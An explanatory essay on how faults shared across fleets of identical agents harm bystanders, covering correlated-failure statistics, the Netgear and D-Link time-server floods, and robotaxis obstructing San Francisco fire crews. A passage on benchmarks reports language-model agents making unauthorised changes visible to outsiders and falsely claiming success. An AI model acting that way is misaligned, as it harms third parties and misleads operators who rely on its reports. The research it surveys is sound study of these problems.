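# Harms that fleets of identical AI agents impose on bystanders

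## Why a fault in many copies costs outsiders

A company that runs driverless taxis writes one program, and every car runs it. Companies that run web crawlers (programs that fetch web pages automatically and in bulk) work the same way, as do companies that run language-model agents (language models that act through tools such as a browser or a command line). This saves money, and one improvement helps every copy. But a mistake in the program also affects every copy, and some of the people it harms never chose to use the product. Documented cases go back at least to 2003, when the faulty copies were home routers.

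Suppose a company has 1,000 small delivery robots on the pavements of a few cities. When a robot has to wait for a green light, it stops on the dropped kerb, the short ramp that lets wheels get from the pavement to the road. This is a sensible place for the robot to wait, but a woman in a wheelchair who arrives at the same corner can't get past it, so she misses the light and perhaps her bus.

A robot's *policy* is the program or trained model that determines what it does in each situation. The 1,000 robots are a *fleet*, many agents that run the same policy, usually under one *operator*, the company that controls the software and can change it in all of them. Waiting on the ramp is a *shared fault*, an unwanted behaviour present in every copy because every copy has the same policy. The woman is a *bystander*, a person or institution that bears a cost of the fleet's behaviour without being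 its customer in that interaction. She is a bystander at the corner even if she ordered lunch from the same company yesterday. Her missed bus is what economists call an *externality*, a cost or benefit that falls on someone outside the transaction that caused it, in this case a successful lunch delivery.

Human couriers also cause externalities, such as when they leave bicycles on ramps, but one courier's bad habit tells you little about the next courier's. Fleets of identical agents differ in this respect. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government, that one flaw in a specification can recur identically across a whole population of agents, which has no analogue in "a workforce of independently minded employees".

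### Four ways copies add up

The simplest way a shared fault harms bystanders is through repetition. The same error recurs wherever its trigger occurs, and with 1,000 robots crossing roads all day, the trigger occurs constantly. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, mention a driving system whose maker programmed it to roll through stop signs at up to 5.6 miles an hour. This led to a recall, the formal process by which a vehicle maker in the US reports and remedies a safety defect. Many human drivers also roll through stop signs, but every car with this feature did so at every suitable junction because they all followed the same programmed instruction.

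Sometimes one event triggers all the copies together. Koopman and Widen describe a concert that overloaded the mobile phone network and left a group of robotaxis stranded on an unrelated street. Stopping was probably defensible for each car, since it is a reasonable response to losing contact with the operator, but the cars caused trouble because they all stopped at once. Koopman and Widen also asked what a power cut or an earthquake would do, and a blackout in San Francisco later provided part of the answer. *Correlated failures* are failures that tend to happen together because the copies share a cause.

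Copies can also converge on a place without anything failing. Suppose each delivery robot works out the best spot to wait between orders, one that is legal, out of traffic and near the restaurants. Because the robots have the same map and the same objective, they all choose the same quiet corner, where one robot would bother nobody but forty block the way. Robotaxis produced this pattern in an Atlanta cul-de-sac. This kind of fault is hard to test for because an engineer who watches any single copy will see it do nothing wrong.

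Finally, copies react to one another. Two robots meet on a narrow pavement, each programmed to give way, and both stand there while a third comes up behind. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, a preliminary paper by two Federal Reserve economists, model such chains with a branching ratio, R, the average number of further agents that one disturbed agent disturbs. If R is below one, the chain dies out after an average of 1/(1 − R) disturbances, including the first. That is two when R is 0.5 and ten when R is 0.9. If R is above one, the chain can spread through a large part of the fleet. They also prove that if agents defer to each other more when conditions are bad, a population can move together even though every agent in it runs a different model. Buying agents from several suppliers therefore wouldn't prevent them from moving together in this way.

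### How many fail in the same hour

Elementary statistics can separate how often copies fail from how often they fail together. Let *n* be the number of copies and *p* the probability that any one copy fails in a given hour. Let ρ (rho) be the correlation between the failures of any two copies: 0 if one copy's failure carries no information about another's, 1 if they all fail or none does. The expected number of failures in the hour is *np*. The variance, which measures how far the number strays from that average, is

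$$\mathrm{Var}(X) = np(1-p)\,[1 + (n-1)\rho]$$

where *X* is the number of copies that fail. The derivation takes two lines. The variance of a sum is the sum of the separate variances plus the covariance of every ordered pair. Each of the *n* copies contributes *p*(1 − *p*), and each of the *n*(*n* − 1) ordered pairs contributes ρ*p*(1 − *p*). Hisakado, Kitsukawa and Mori, in *Correlated Binomial Models and Correlation Structures*, give the same result in a slightly different arrangement.

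If each of the 1,000 robots has a 1 in 1,000 chance of stalling in any hour, then on average one robot stalls per hour, whatever ρ is, but the standard deviation (the square root of the variance) depends on ρ.

| ρ | Expected stalls per hour | Standard deviation | What the hours look like |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | about 1 | None in 37% of hours; six or more in roughly one hour in 1,700 |
| 0.1 | 1 | about 10 | None in about 96% of hours; about 24 on average in the rest |
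| 1 | 1 | about 32 | None in 99.9% of hours; all 1,000 in the remaining 0.1% |

The last column of the middle row needs an extra assumption, because ρ determines the variance but not the whole distribution. That entry uses the beta-binomial, one of the distributions that Hisakado and colleagues study, in which *p* varies at random from hour to hour.

If the stalls are independent, a city crew that can move five robots an hour would cope in all but about five hours of the year. If ρ is 1, the crew would have nothing to do for about six weeks on average, and then 1,000 robots would be standing in the road. The city could pay for a crew big enough for that hour and leave it idle the rest of the time, or it could keep the small crew and let people wait. Either way, the city bears the burden. The operator would expect about 8,760 stalls a year in every row, so a yearly average would not show the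 difference.

When failures are positively correlated, adding copies to a fleet does not remove the uncertainty about what share of them will fail. If each copy fails with probability *p* and any two failures have correlation ρ, the variance of that share falls towards ρ*p*(1 − *p*) as the fleet grows, but never below it. The limit is zero when ρ is zero, which is why insurers like many small independent risks. Nagaraj and Lee prove a more general version and conclude that a fleet on one shared model deserves no credit for diversification.

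They go further and put the correlation of such a fleet close to 1, which seems too high as a general rule. A shared fault need not produce simultaneous failures. The robots all wait on ramps, but they reach their ramps at different times, so the hourly ρ for that fault is near zero and the damage comes through a large *np*. A phone outage pushes ρ towards 1 for every robot in the affected city and does nothing to the robots elsewhere. The correlation belongs to the fault and its trigger as much as to the software. (Nagaraj and Lee say plainly that all their numbers are illustrative.)

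Measurements for language-model agents are scarce. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) cites a study by McDonnell and colleagues of a triage system with three agents, in which joint errors were 3.53 times as frequent as they would be if the agents erred independently, and the correlation was 0.612. Even different models share some faults. Reid and colleagues cite a comparison by Kim and colleagues of more than 350 language models, in which two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote that agents built on the same base model may show correlated failures, but that empirical evidence of this in deployed multi-agent systems "remains limited". The report covers general-purpose AI and not driverless cars, for which Koopman and Widen had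 already reported "numerous" mass strandings.

### Why the operator may not see the harm

An operator learns about problems from customers, who complain and cancel, and from crashes, which it usually has to report. But no one tells it how many wheelchair users missed a crossing light because of a fault in its fleet. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) draws the standard economic conclusion that companies will probably spend too little on preventing harm from AI, because much of that harm falls on third parties.

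The robotaxi company Waymo publishes more safety data than most. Its *Safety Impact* page covers 271.3 million miles without a human driver, up to June 2026. It reports 95% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than average human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 93% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. These figures include some harm to bystanders, but the headline outcomes are injuries and airbag deployments, and the comparison includes a crash only if something touched the Waymo car. The figures therefore would not change if a car blocked a fire engine for ten minutes without touching anything.

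Engineering standards have had a similar gap. Koopman and Widen note that ISO 26262, a main safety standard for road vehicles, defines harm as physical injury or damage to persons and addresses harm caused by malfunctions. A robotaxi that stops because it cannot handle a situation safely may be working as designed. Stopping lowers the risk of a crash, but if the robotaxi blocks a fire engine, it raises the risk for the people waiting for help. UL 4600, a later standard for autonomous vehicles, also counts damage to property and the environment as losses.

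Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) called a version of this problem "negative side effects" in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, and illustrated it with a robot that has to move a box across a room. If the designers reward the robot only for moving the box, it will probably knock over a vase that stands in its way. They could add a penalty for breaking vases, but a room contains too many other breakable things to list. They could penalise any change from the room's initial state, but then the robot has a reason to stop other people from changing things too. Or they could compare the outcome with what would have happened had the robot done nothing. Amodei and colleagues pointed out that suddenly doing nothing can also be harmful, for example if the robot is carrying something heavy. (A robotaxi that stops dead in a traffic lane has much the same difficulty.) They added that avoiding side effects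 was a proxy for avoiding negative externalities, because a side effect that everyone likes does no harm.

By 2020, this had led to enough research for a survey, *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020), which attributed the problem to agents with incomplete models of the world. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) objected that ignorance is only part of the problem, because the people who control a system sometimes know whom it hurts and build it anyway.

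*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) directly measured side effects in language-model agents by testing 11 models on 201 office tasks with email, calendars and support tickets. In one task, the agent is asked to move a meeting to 11 o'clock. Some of the guests work for other companies, and the agent may send them invitations that the user never asked for. In 15.2% of the runs the agent made a change that the user had not authorised, and in 7.6% the change was visible to outsiders. Among runs that counted as successful, 12.8% included an unauthorised change, but this somewhat overstates the problem because any run on the deliberately ambiguous tasks counted as a success. Without those tasks the figure is 4.1%. The benchmark also doesn't measure how much harm a change did, so an unwanted invitation counts the same as something much worse.

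Two other studies from the same year suggest that operators may not notice the damage. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) uses the term "harmful success" for a coding agent that finishes the job but does damage along the way, and warns that the finished job may reassure the user. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) averaged results from 16 models and found collateral changes in 1.5% of runs in the baseline version of its tasks and 20.0% when several hazards were present together. False claims of success rose from 27.4% to 61.4%. An operator that relies on its agents' own reports would therefore be misled more often in the conditions where collateral changes are more common.

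Nearly all of this work scores one agent on one task. An impact penalty would be close to zero for a single robot waiting on a quiet corner. If forty robots waited there and blocked it, the sum of their individual penalties would still be small and would not reflect the blockage.

### Why each bystander sees one event

The woman in the wheelchair saw one robot on one ramp, and it might simply have had a flat battery. In *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025) start from the premise that a person who suffers a harm cannot tell an isolated incident from a pattern until someone combines many people's reports. They propose a public database for each system, with a statistical test that runs as reports arrive and flags any group that appears more often than its share of the population would predict. On vaccine side effects and mortgage decisions, the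 method identified groups already known to fare worse, using only a fraction of the data that had first revealed the disparities.

The test is harder to apply to bystanders than to patients or borrowers because it requires knowing who was exposed. A bank has a list of everyone who applied for a loan, but nobody records who passed a delivery robot. Bystanders also may not know whose robot it was or where to complain. *Attribution* means showing which operator, and which behaviour of its policy, caused a harm. It usually takes someone who has many reports in one place, such as a city department, a server administrator with logs, or a persistent journalist.

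Legal rules can also split a pattern into single events. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) observes that SB 53, California's law on advanced AI models, refers to "a single incident" and has no provision for adding incidents up. EU rules, by contrast, require banks and other financial firms to group computer incidents that share a root cause. Grouping can greatly raise the severity rating. When users of the chatbot Grok were making about 6,700 non-consensual images an hour, one image might have rated 2 or 3 on a severity scale, and the whole episode 4 or 5.

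### One update reaches every copy

Because the robots all run the same policy, a fault in it harms many bystanders but is also unusually easy to repair. A company that wants to change the habits of 1,000 human couriers has to persuade each of them, and some will forget. With 1,000 robots, its engineers edit the policy once, test it and put the new version on a server, and by the next morning no robot in the fleet waits on ramps. Each robot gets the new version through an *over-the-air update*: it downloads the policy over a mobile or wireless network, checks that it comes from the operator, installs it and restarts.

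Nagaraj and Lee list a bad model update among the shocks that hit every agent at once, and recommend that a firm validate its agents again whenever the underlying model changes version. In April 2025, OpenAI changed ChatGPT's personality for the worse and withdrew the change about a week later. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) attributes the quick discovery to how serious and widespread the problem was, since no formal system existed for collecting reports of such problems. The people affected were also the product's own users, who could see the change and knew whom to blame.

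Operators can limit the danger by sending an update to a few copies first, though a small trial catches only common faults. Suppose a company tests new software on 10 of its 1,000 robots for a day, and a fault in it makes each robot fail on average once every 1,000 hours. The trial covers 240 robot-hours, so the company should expect 0.24 failures and has about a 79% chance of seeing none. If it then updates all 1,000 robots, it will get about 24 failures a day. Even a failure during the trial helps only if someone records it, and a company that logs only late lunches and collisions will miss a blocked ramp.

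A device sold without a way to download updates keeps its fault until its owner installs a fix by hand or throws the device away.

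## 2003–2006: routers that flooded public time servers

By the end of June 2003, Netgear had made 707,147 home routers with a software fault. Each contained the address of the same time server at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, and together they sent it more traffic than the university's network could handle. Dave Plonka, who worked on the network, found the cause and described it in *Flawed Routers Flood University of Wisconsin Internet Time Server* (University of Wisconsin, 2003). Two years later, D-Link routers with a similar fault flooded a time server run by a volunteer in Denmark.

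Each router set its clock with a short fixed program, not AI. The case still resembles the later ones with driverless cars and software agents in that the routers were identical copies, their mistake harmed an outsider, and an oddity in their traffic led investigators to the product. The big difference is that Netgear couldn't update the routers itself and had to rely on their owners to do it.

### Why blocking the requests made things worse

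Routers and other computers set their clocks by sending a short request to a time server, which replies with the current time. The rules for this exchange are called the Network Time Protocol, or NTP. In *The Rising Tide*, Richard Clayton, a security researcher at Cambridge, describes the servers as a pyramid. Those at the top, known as stratum 1, take the time from atomic clocks or GPS satellites. Stratum 2 servers take it from stratum 1, and so on down. Home equipment should use a server near the bottom, but this is only a convention, and a careless manufacturer can ignore it.

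Netgear fixed the address of the Wisconsin server in its routers' firmware (the software stored in the device), so owners couldn't choose another. If a request went unanswered, the router sent another every second until a reply arrived. After a reply, it waited between one minute and 24 hours, depending on the model and version. In *Coping with Overload on the Network Time Protocol Public Servers*, Mills, Levine and colleagues write that well-behaved software sends one request a minute at first, then slows to one every fifteen minutes.

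The effect of the retry rule is easy to calculate. Let *N* be the number of routers, *T* the normal wait in seconds, and *u* the share of routers that are getting no reply. A router that gets replies sends 1/*T* requests a second, and a router that doesn't sends one. The total number of requests per second is therefore

$$Q = N\left[\frac{1-u}{T} + u\right]$$

Suppose there are 700,000 routers and they all normally wait ten minutes. Each request is 76 bytes long.

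| Share of routers without a reply | Requests per second | Traffic, megabits per second |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 1,170 | 0.7 |
| 1% | about 8,200 | 5 |
| 10% | about 71,000 | 43 |
| 100% | 700,000 | 426 |

When 1% of the routers get no reply, they send about 86% of the requests. When none of the routers get a reply, the load is 600 times its level when the server works normally.

On the morning of 14 May 2003, traffic into the university began to climb from its usual peak of about 40,000 packets a second (a packet is a small block of data that can hold one time request). By 11 o'clock, the staff had identified the extra packets as time requests. They assumed that someone was deliberately flooding the server, so they blocked the packets at the border of WiscNet, the university's internet provider. This is a normal response to an attack, and they expected the attacker to give up within hours.

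But the block meant that none of these routers could get a reply. Whenever a router finished its normal wait, it sent a request, got no reply and began to send one every second. Only a reply could end the retries, so the number of routers sending every second kept growing, and none stopped unless someone switched it off. When the staff looked again a month later, the block was discarding more than 250,000 packets (over 150 megabits) a second, and the rate was still rising. Mills and colleagues put the highest rate above 285,000 packets a second. *The Internet of Things Old and Unmanaged* (Plonka and Boschi, 2016) reports that the flood subsided when the university started answering the requests again.

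Congestion can start the same process even without a block. When a full network loses some replies, the routers waiting for them retry every second and fill it further. As Clayton points out, the routers that got through may send their next request before the others get their first reply. In August 2003, when the server was answering, a flood still reached about 100,000 packets a second before it died down. A few hundred routers never stopped. Some may have been behind a firewall that discarded the replies, which an owner could easily set up by accident.

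In Australia that year, about 85,000 routers made by SMC Networks were each contacting time servers at CSIRO, the national research agency, a few times a day. CSIRO decided this was too much traffic and blocked them, but each router then began sending two requests a minute. CSIRO eventually moved its servers to secret addresses.

Engineers already knew how to prevent this. A device can double its wait after every failure, retrying after one second, then two, then four. After ten doublings the wait is about 17 minutes, and 700,000 unanswered routers would together send fewer than 700 requests a second, compared with 1,170 when everything works (the first row of the table).

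### How Plonka traced the routers

Plonka's best clue was that nearly all the requests had the same source port, 23457, even though they came from a great many addresses. A source port is a number that the sending machine puts on a packet so that the reply reaches the right program, and unrelated machines would not normally all use the same one. At first the staff thought a clumsy attacker was forging the addresses.

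In June, Plonka let a few of the packets through and examined them. They were correctly formed requests, and many senders produced about one a second. The source addresses belonged to real machines, and the packets arrived by the routes expected from those machines. The port number now had a more innocent explanation, that a programmer had typed it into a product.

None of the machines were on campus, so Plonka chose two at other universities and asked the network staff there to find them. Both were Netgear routers. Plonka then downloaded firmware from Netgear's website and found the port number 23457 and the Wisconsin server's address in its readable text. Other companies' products could have used the same port, but this evidence left little doubt that Netgear routers were the source.

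The university was lucky to have such a clear signature. It let the staff block the faulty routers while still serving everyone else, and later count them. They saw more than 500,000 in a single day.

Netgear was harder to reach. Plonka emailed its support department and several employees on 16 June and heard nothing for days. He left messages for two executives, then guessed the email addresses of others and told them he had a full account of the incident ready to publish. On 19 June, the director of support left a voicemail confirming a fault in the code. (The support department took 23 days to answer his original email.) Netgear and the university then set up a group of about fifteen people to look for a solution.

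### A fix that few owners would install

Netgear released its first corrected firmware in July 2003. Neither the company nor the university expected this to solve the problem, because the routers seemed to work well and few owners knew their routers kept time. Most owners had not registered their routers, so Netgear had no practical way to contact them. A recall would have failed for the same reasons.

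The group briefly considered having the server send the wrong time so that router owners would notice a problem. Trinity College Dublin had reduced its traffic this way after a Windows clock program overloaded its web server in 2002. But most owners of Netgear routers would not have noticed, and the university's legitimate users would also have got the wrong time.

That left two options, both of which put work on the university. It could withdraw the server's address from the internet's routing tables, so that other networks would drop the requests before they reached Wisconsin. This might have meant giving up a block of 4,096 addresses, probably for as long as the routers lasted. Or it could keep answering, with several servers in different cities sharing one address, so that the failure of one wouldn't start another flood. The university chose to keep answering (Plonka, 2005, *Embedding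 Globally-Routable Internet Addresses Considered Harmful*), in effect agreeing to run a time service for Netgear's customers.

Netgear gave the university $375,000 over three years, officially to improve wireless security and extend the campus network. Clayton reports the figure in *When firmware attacks! (DDoS by D-Link)*, a post on the blog Light Blue Touchpaper, and hints that the gift was less spontaneous than it looked. The payment came to about 53 cents for each faulty router. In his paper, Clayton observed that it was evidently too small, or too little known, to influence other manufacturers.

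The number of active routers peaked near November 2003. When Plonka and Boschi counted again on 3 April 2016, about 3,550 were still sending requests, nearly thirteen years after Netgear corrected the code. A curve through the start and end of the data gives a half-life of 590 days, much shorter than the five years Plonka guessed in 2003. Plonka and Boschi suggest that the early decline may simply reflect the natural lifetime of the product, which would mean that the traffic fell mainly because people threw their routers away.

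Plonka's 2005 document, published by the internet's main standards body, also made recommendations to manufacturers. It advised them to build in a domain name they control instead of someone else's numerical address, because they can later point a name at a different server. It placed much of the responsibility on manufacturers because consumers could not be relied on to fix faults. But it recommended that any mechanism for reconfiguring devices remotely be left off by default, because attackers might take it over, a risk that over-the-air updates share.

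Plonka and Boschi later judged that these recommendations had made little difference, because the standards body can't enforce them. They wanted independent laboratories to test internet products, as laboratories already do for electrical goods. Product reviews had been no substitute for such testing, since the faulty routers had won numerous "Editors' Choice" awards from magazines. One reviewer who had recommended the routers blamed publishers for not paying for proper tests.

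### One volunteer against D-Link

Poul-Henning Kamp, a Danish programmer, ran a stratum 1 time server without pay at the Danish Internet Exchange. The exchange, where internet companies connect their networks, waived its fee. About 2,000 systems used the server legitimately. Its entry in the public directory restricted it to other servers on networks at the exchange and added "please, no client use".

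In the late summer of 2005, Kamp noticed that much of his traffic used version 1 of the time protocol, which was long obsolete. His legitimate users all had version 4. He too suspected an attack and asked Clayton to trace it. On 1 November, a typical day, 3.19 million version 1 packets arrived from 276,256 addresses. The addresses were spread across internet providers in a way that would have been very hard to fake.

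Clayton recognised one of the British addresses as belonging to a man he had helped with a computer problem a decade earlier. The man and his stepson took about a week to work out that the requests came from their D-Link DI-624 wireless router. Clayton bought the same model on eBay. Its firmware held a list of 63 time servers, including Kamp's, and the router sent a version 1 request to one of them every 30 seconds.

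The Netgear flood at Wisconsin was several thousand times larger than this one. In a mailing-list thread called *Open Letter to D-Link about their NTP vandalism*, a network operator who ran public time servers calculated that Kamp was receiving only about 22 kilobits a second, and the arithmetic is right. But Kamp's free connection had a traffic limit, and he faced a bill of about $8,800 a year, according to The Register's *D-Link accused of 'killing' time servers* (2006). Clayton estimated that D-Link could have run time servers for all its customers for about $1,000 a month in bandwidth.

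Kamp contacted D-Link in November 2005 and spent the next five months dealing with its Californian lawyer, according to a letter of his quoted in *Misuse of NTP Servers by Hardware Manufactures* (Glenn, 2006). By his account, he was told he had no claim and was accused of extortion. In the mailing-list thread, Borchers (2006) quoted him as saying that he believed he could sue only in Taiwan or the United States and couldn't afford to. Clayton thought others in Kamp's position would have similar trouble because suing abroad is difficult, each victim may lose too little to justify a case, and local regulators have little interest in a small technical fault that harms someone in another country.

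A technical defence also failed. After the Wisconsin flood, the designers of the time protocol had added a "kiss of death", a reply that instructs a device to stop sending requests. Kamp tried it, but the D-Link routers ignored it, according to a passage from his letter that Shrdlu (2006) posted to the same thread.

On 7 April 2006, Kamp published the letter on his website, and the press picked it up. Within about a week, he told Computerworld that he was hopeful of a deal and that the letter had helped the negotiations (*'Time geek' hopeful of deal with D-Link*). He and D-Link announced a settlement on 27 April. Kamp (2006) posted their statement, which mentioned no payment. D-Link's existing products would have "authorized access" to his server, and new ones would not use it.

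The settlement allowed existing routers to keep querying Kamp's server because D-Link had no way to stop them. D-Link had already removed the server from the DI-624's list in firmware dated April 2005, months before Kamp noticed the traffic, but this didn't change routers whose owners never updated them. The settlement also didn't cover the operators of the other servers on the list. In Light Blue Touchpaper's *D-Link settles!*, Clayton wondered whether D-Link would also stop using the other stratum 1 servers. The newest firmware he could find for British DI-624s that month still listed two servers that were closed to the public.

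## 2021–2023: driverless cars obstruct San Francisco

In the autumn of 2021, Waymo's self-driving test cars kept entering a dead-end block of 15th Avenue in San Francisco, where they had to turn round and leave. Jennifer King, who lived there, said that up to 50 came on some days, "literally every five minutes" (GBH, *Self-driving Waymo cars gather in a San Francisco neighborhood, confusing residents*, 2021). A neighbour thought it had been going on for six to eight weeks, perhaps longer.

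Each car carried a human driver for emergencies, but the drivers told King only that the car was programmed and they were doing their job. Waymo said in CBS News' *Self-driving cars keep turning down a dead-end San Francisco street* that its cars were obeying the same road rules as everyone else, and pointed to a city programme that limits traffic on 30 residential corridors, one of them close by. If Waymo's policy kept its cars off that corridor and its map routed them down 15th Avenue instead, every car that came that way would make the same turn. A human driver would probably remember the dead end next time, but the cars would keep going there until someone changed the map or the policy.

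The residents noticed the pattern because they were working from home and heard every car. They could also see whose cars they were, so they didn't need the kind of investigation that the router floods had required.

### Why Cruise's cars stopped in groups

On 28 June 2022, 13 driverless cars run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, stopped on Gough Street, a main road through the city, and blocked several lanes. Cruise had launched its commercial driverless service less than a week earlier. Its staff had to move the cars by hand, which took hours. The count of 13 comes from a filing by the City and County of San Francisco (2023) to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator. Early press reports put the number only at more than six. Cruise apologised and said that an issue had made some of its cars "cluster together", according to Automotive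 Fleet's *Cruise Robotaxis Block Street in San Francisco*.

Cruise later blamed the cars' connection to its remote advisers, the staff who help when a car's software can't determine how to proceed. It told NHTSA that the Origin, a planned model with the same driving system, could drive for a time without a connection unless it needed remote help. A poor connection is therefore worst for a car that is already stuck. That car blocks the lane for the next Cruise car, which may then need help over the same poor connection. This probably explains the group on Gough Street, but it has not been established.

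On the night of Friday 11 August 2023, about ten Cruise cars stopped in North Beach, a San Francisco neighbourhood with narrow streets. According to Fortune (2023), Cruise told a local newspaper that a large festival had caused "wireless bandwidth constraints". The festival was in Golden Gate Park, more than four miles away. Koopman and Widen's example of robotaxis stranded by a distant concert appears to be this incident.

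Five days later Cruise changed its account, according to KTVU's *Outside Lands not to blame* (2023). It now said that a pedestrian had deliberately interfered with one car, which stopped to wait for a remote adviser. More pedestrians touched the car and prolonged the wait, while other Cruise cars picking up or dropping off passengers queued behind it. Cruise said limited bandwidth had slowed the advisers but had not caused the first car to stop. The cars were moving again after about 15 minutes.

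The city doubted that one person touching a car could have blocked them all, because the cars had stopped on more than one street and the videos didn't make clear how it could have happened. Aaron Peskin, a member of the city's Board of Supervisors, said that however the cars got stuck, Cruise's advisers had been unable to reach them in time. His point holds for the people stuck behind the cars, but the two explanations call for different fixes. Cruise needed a better connection or cars that asked for less help if bandwidth was the problem, and cars that could find a way around a stopped one if a single prankster could stop all ten. Cruise planned to give the Origin SIM cards from all three major phone networks, which would help if one network failed, but a festival crowd probably slows all three.

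In March 2023, Cruise told NHTSA that after a series of improvements it had seen no cluster on a similar scale since June 2022. City records show incidents involving eight or more Cruise cars on both 11 and 12 May 2023. The city's table lists 28 incidents with more than one Cruise car between September 2022 and June 2023, though the accompanying text gives the number as 21. Most involved two cars. On 16 May, three Cruise cars blocked the way in and out of a fire station.

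### The fire department's log

San Francisco firefighters began reporting driverless cars on the fire department's general form for odd events, the *Unusual Occurrence* report. The first of these reports describes the morning of 5 April 2022, when Engine 12 was on its way to a fire and came up behind a garbage truck that had stopped in its lane. The engine would normally have gone round the truck, but a Cruise car with nobody in the driver's seat came the other way and stopped beside it. The engine could not move until the garbage collector ran back and drove the truck away. An officer who read the report had long imagined two self-driving cars stopped side by side at a red light, blocking a fire engine because neither would cross the light to let it through.

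In June 2022, a driverless car stopped in front of hoses full of water and then drove over them. In January 2023, a Cruise car stopped on top of a hose, between an engine and its crew. After a firefighter reached an operator through the car's intercom, Cruise took another five minutes to move the car. At least four reports describe incidents on one stormy day, 21 March 2023. On Clay Street that night, two Cruise cars drove through caution tape, caught a fallen trolleybus wire on their roofs and dragged it for half a block. The transit agency had already cut the power to the wire.

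By April, officers were noting in their reports that obstruction by driverless cars was becoming a daily problem. In June, the department renamed the reports "Autonomous Vehicle Incident", according to Mission Local (2023).

Fire chief Jeanine Nicholson and other city officials presented the log at a state hearing on 7 August 2023. *Driverless AV Safety and First Responders* (Nicholson, Luttropp and colleagues, 2023) puts the total at about 50 written reports so far that year. The reports covered cars that blocked fire stations or crews on the way to an emergency, entered emergency scenes, drove unpredictably near them, or hit or nearly hit firefighters and their equipment. The city also kept broader tallies, which are easy to confuse with this one.

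| Number | What it covers | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|
| 48 | Cruise cars stopped in traffic, to September 2022 | Callers to 911 and social media users |
| 92 | Unplanned stops, mostly by Cruise cars, 29 May to 31 December 2022 | Callers to 911 |
| About 50 | Interference with fire crews by any company's cars, January to early August 2023 | Fire crews, in writing |
| Almost 600 | All incidents with any company's cars, from the start of driverless service to early August 2023 | The public and city staff |
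| 431 | Incidents with Cruise cars only, to 16 August 2023 | The public and city staff |

The city couldn't tell whether these numbers had grown because the fleets grew, because people learned to report incidents, or because the cars drove worse. It had no count of all unexpected stops, because the companies did not disclose one. It was also sure that it was missing many incidents, because police officers, parking officers and school crossing guards often saw the cars go wrong but couldn't leave their work to report it. Fifty reports is few compared with the fire department's workload (its busiest engine answers about 9,100 calls a year). But a fire can double in size in a minute, and on 26 July a Cruise car that drove into a fire scene took 30 minutes to leave.

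Cruise answered at the hearing that its cars had fewer than half as many collisions as human drivers, as Courthouse News reported. It also disclosed that its staff had gone out to retrieve cars 177 times between 1 January and 18 July, nearly once a day, and had taken 14 minutes on average. The city objected that Cruise had not explained when it started timing. It added that retrievals might be the smallest group of incidents that mattered, since a car that blocks a fire engine for five minutes and then drives off doesn't need to be retrieved. When NHTSA asked for a year of data on those other stops, Cruise could supply only about six weeks because it didn't keep the data for long.

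Waymo responded that it had trained 2,500 police officers, firefighters and other emergency workers to deal with its cars, including more than 900 in San Francisco, and had a dedicated phone line for them. City officials replied that the courses did not address the current problems and that it was the cars that needed training. Both companies said that emergency workers could sometimes take control of a car themselves, to which Nicholson replied, "It's not our job to babysit their vehicles." Both also acknowledged that their remote advisers had made mistakes in some of the incidents the companies reviewed.

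The reports led city officials to broaden their definition of a safety problem. In September 2022 they had written mainly about cars that broke down in traffic. A year later they wrote about "street interference incidents", which also included cars that failed to give way or drove into fire scenes. They still considered rates of severe and fatal crashes extremely important, and they welcomed Cruise's cars keeping to the speed limit. But crash rates did not reflect most of the incidents their staff were seeing.

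In March 2023 a Cruise car ran into the back of a San Francisco bus. Cruise had to report the crash, and it recalled 300 cars. Six months earlier, another Cruise car had entered a junction after a light-rail train had started to cross, narrowly missed the train and blocked it for seven minutes. About 140 passengers had to get off late at night, and others were waiting down the line. However, no state or federal regulator required a report of this incident. The city knew of no agency that collected data on such hazards, so the people the cars obstructed had to collect it themselves.

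### Who could restrict the service

California divides the power to approve robotaxis between two state agencies. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether a company may run driverless cars on public roads. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) decides whether the company may carry passengers in them, and requires the DMV's permit first, as its *CPUC Approves Permits for Cruise and Waymo to Charge Fares* (2023) explains. San Francisco grants neither permit and could only object to them. It could ticket a car for stopping illegally, but a gap in state law prevented police from citing a driverless car for a moving violation, such as failing to give way to a fire engine, for which a human driver pays $490. Police began sending manufacturers notices of such violations only in July 2026.

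In December 2022 Cruise asked the commission to let it charge for driverless rides throughout the city at any hour. At the time it could charge only in part of the city, between 10 pm and 6 am. San Francisco protested. It wanted the commission to keep the commercial service out of downtown and peak hours, let the fleet grow only in steps, and publish more data first.

According to the California Public Utilities Commission's *Resolution TL-19145* (2023), the commission's staff treated this as a comment rather than a proper protest, because a protest may not reopen an earlier decision or rest purely on policy objections. Cruise argued that the DMV was responsible for overseeing the technical performance of its cars, that the commission had no jurisdiction over their effects on traffic and transit, and that the city could enforce traffic law itself. This left the city to deal with moving violations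 that its police could not cite.

The commission's test also favoured customers over bystanders. Its staff assessed whether Cruise had submitted a complete and reasonable Passenger Safety Plan, which describes how a company will protect the people inside its cars. A company could meet that requirement even if its cars blocked fire engines. Many customers had good reason to want the service, though. The 39 groups and individuals who wrote in support included the National Federation of the Blind and the United Spinal Association, some of whose members cannot drive.

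City officials won a two-month delay, according to the Los Angeles Times (2023). Fox Business' *San Francisco robotaxi expansion approved by California Public Utilities Commission* reported that the commission approved the expansion on 10 August 2023 by three votes to one, with one commissioner absent. The decision allowed Cruise and Waymo to charge for driverless rides throughout the city, day and night. Commissioner John Reynolds conceded that the commission did not yet have the data to compare the cars with human drivers, but he believed the cars could make roads safer. The commission acknowledged the emergency services' concerns and left any new requirements to a later rulemaking.

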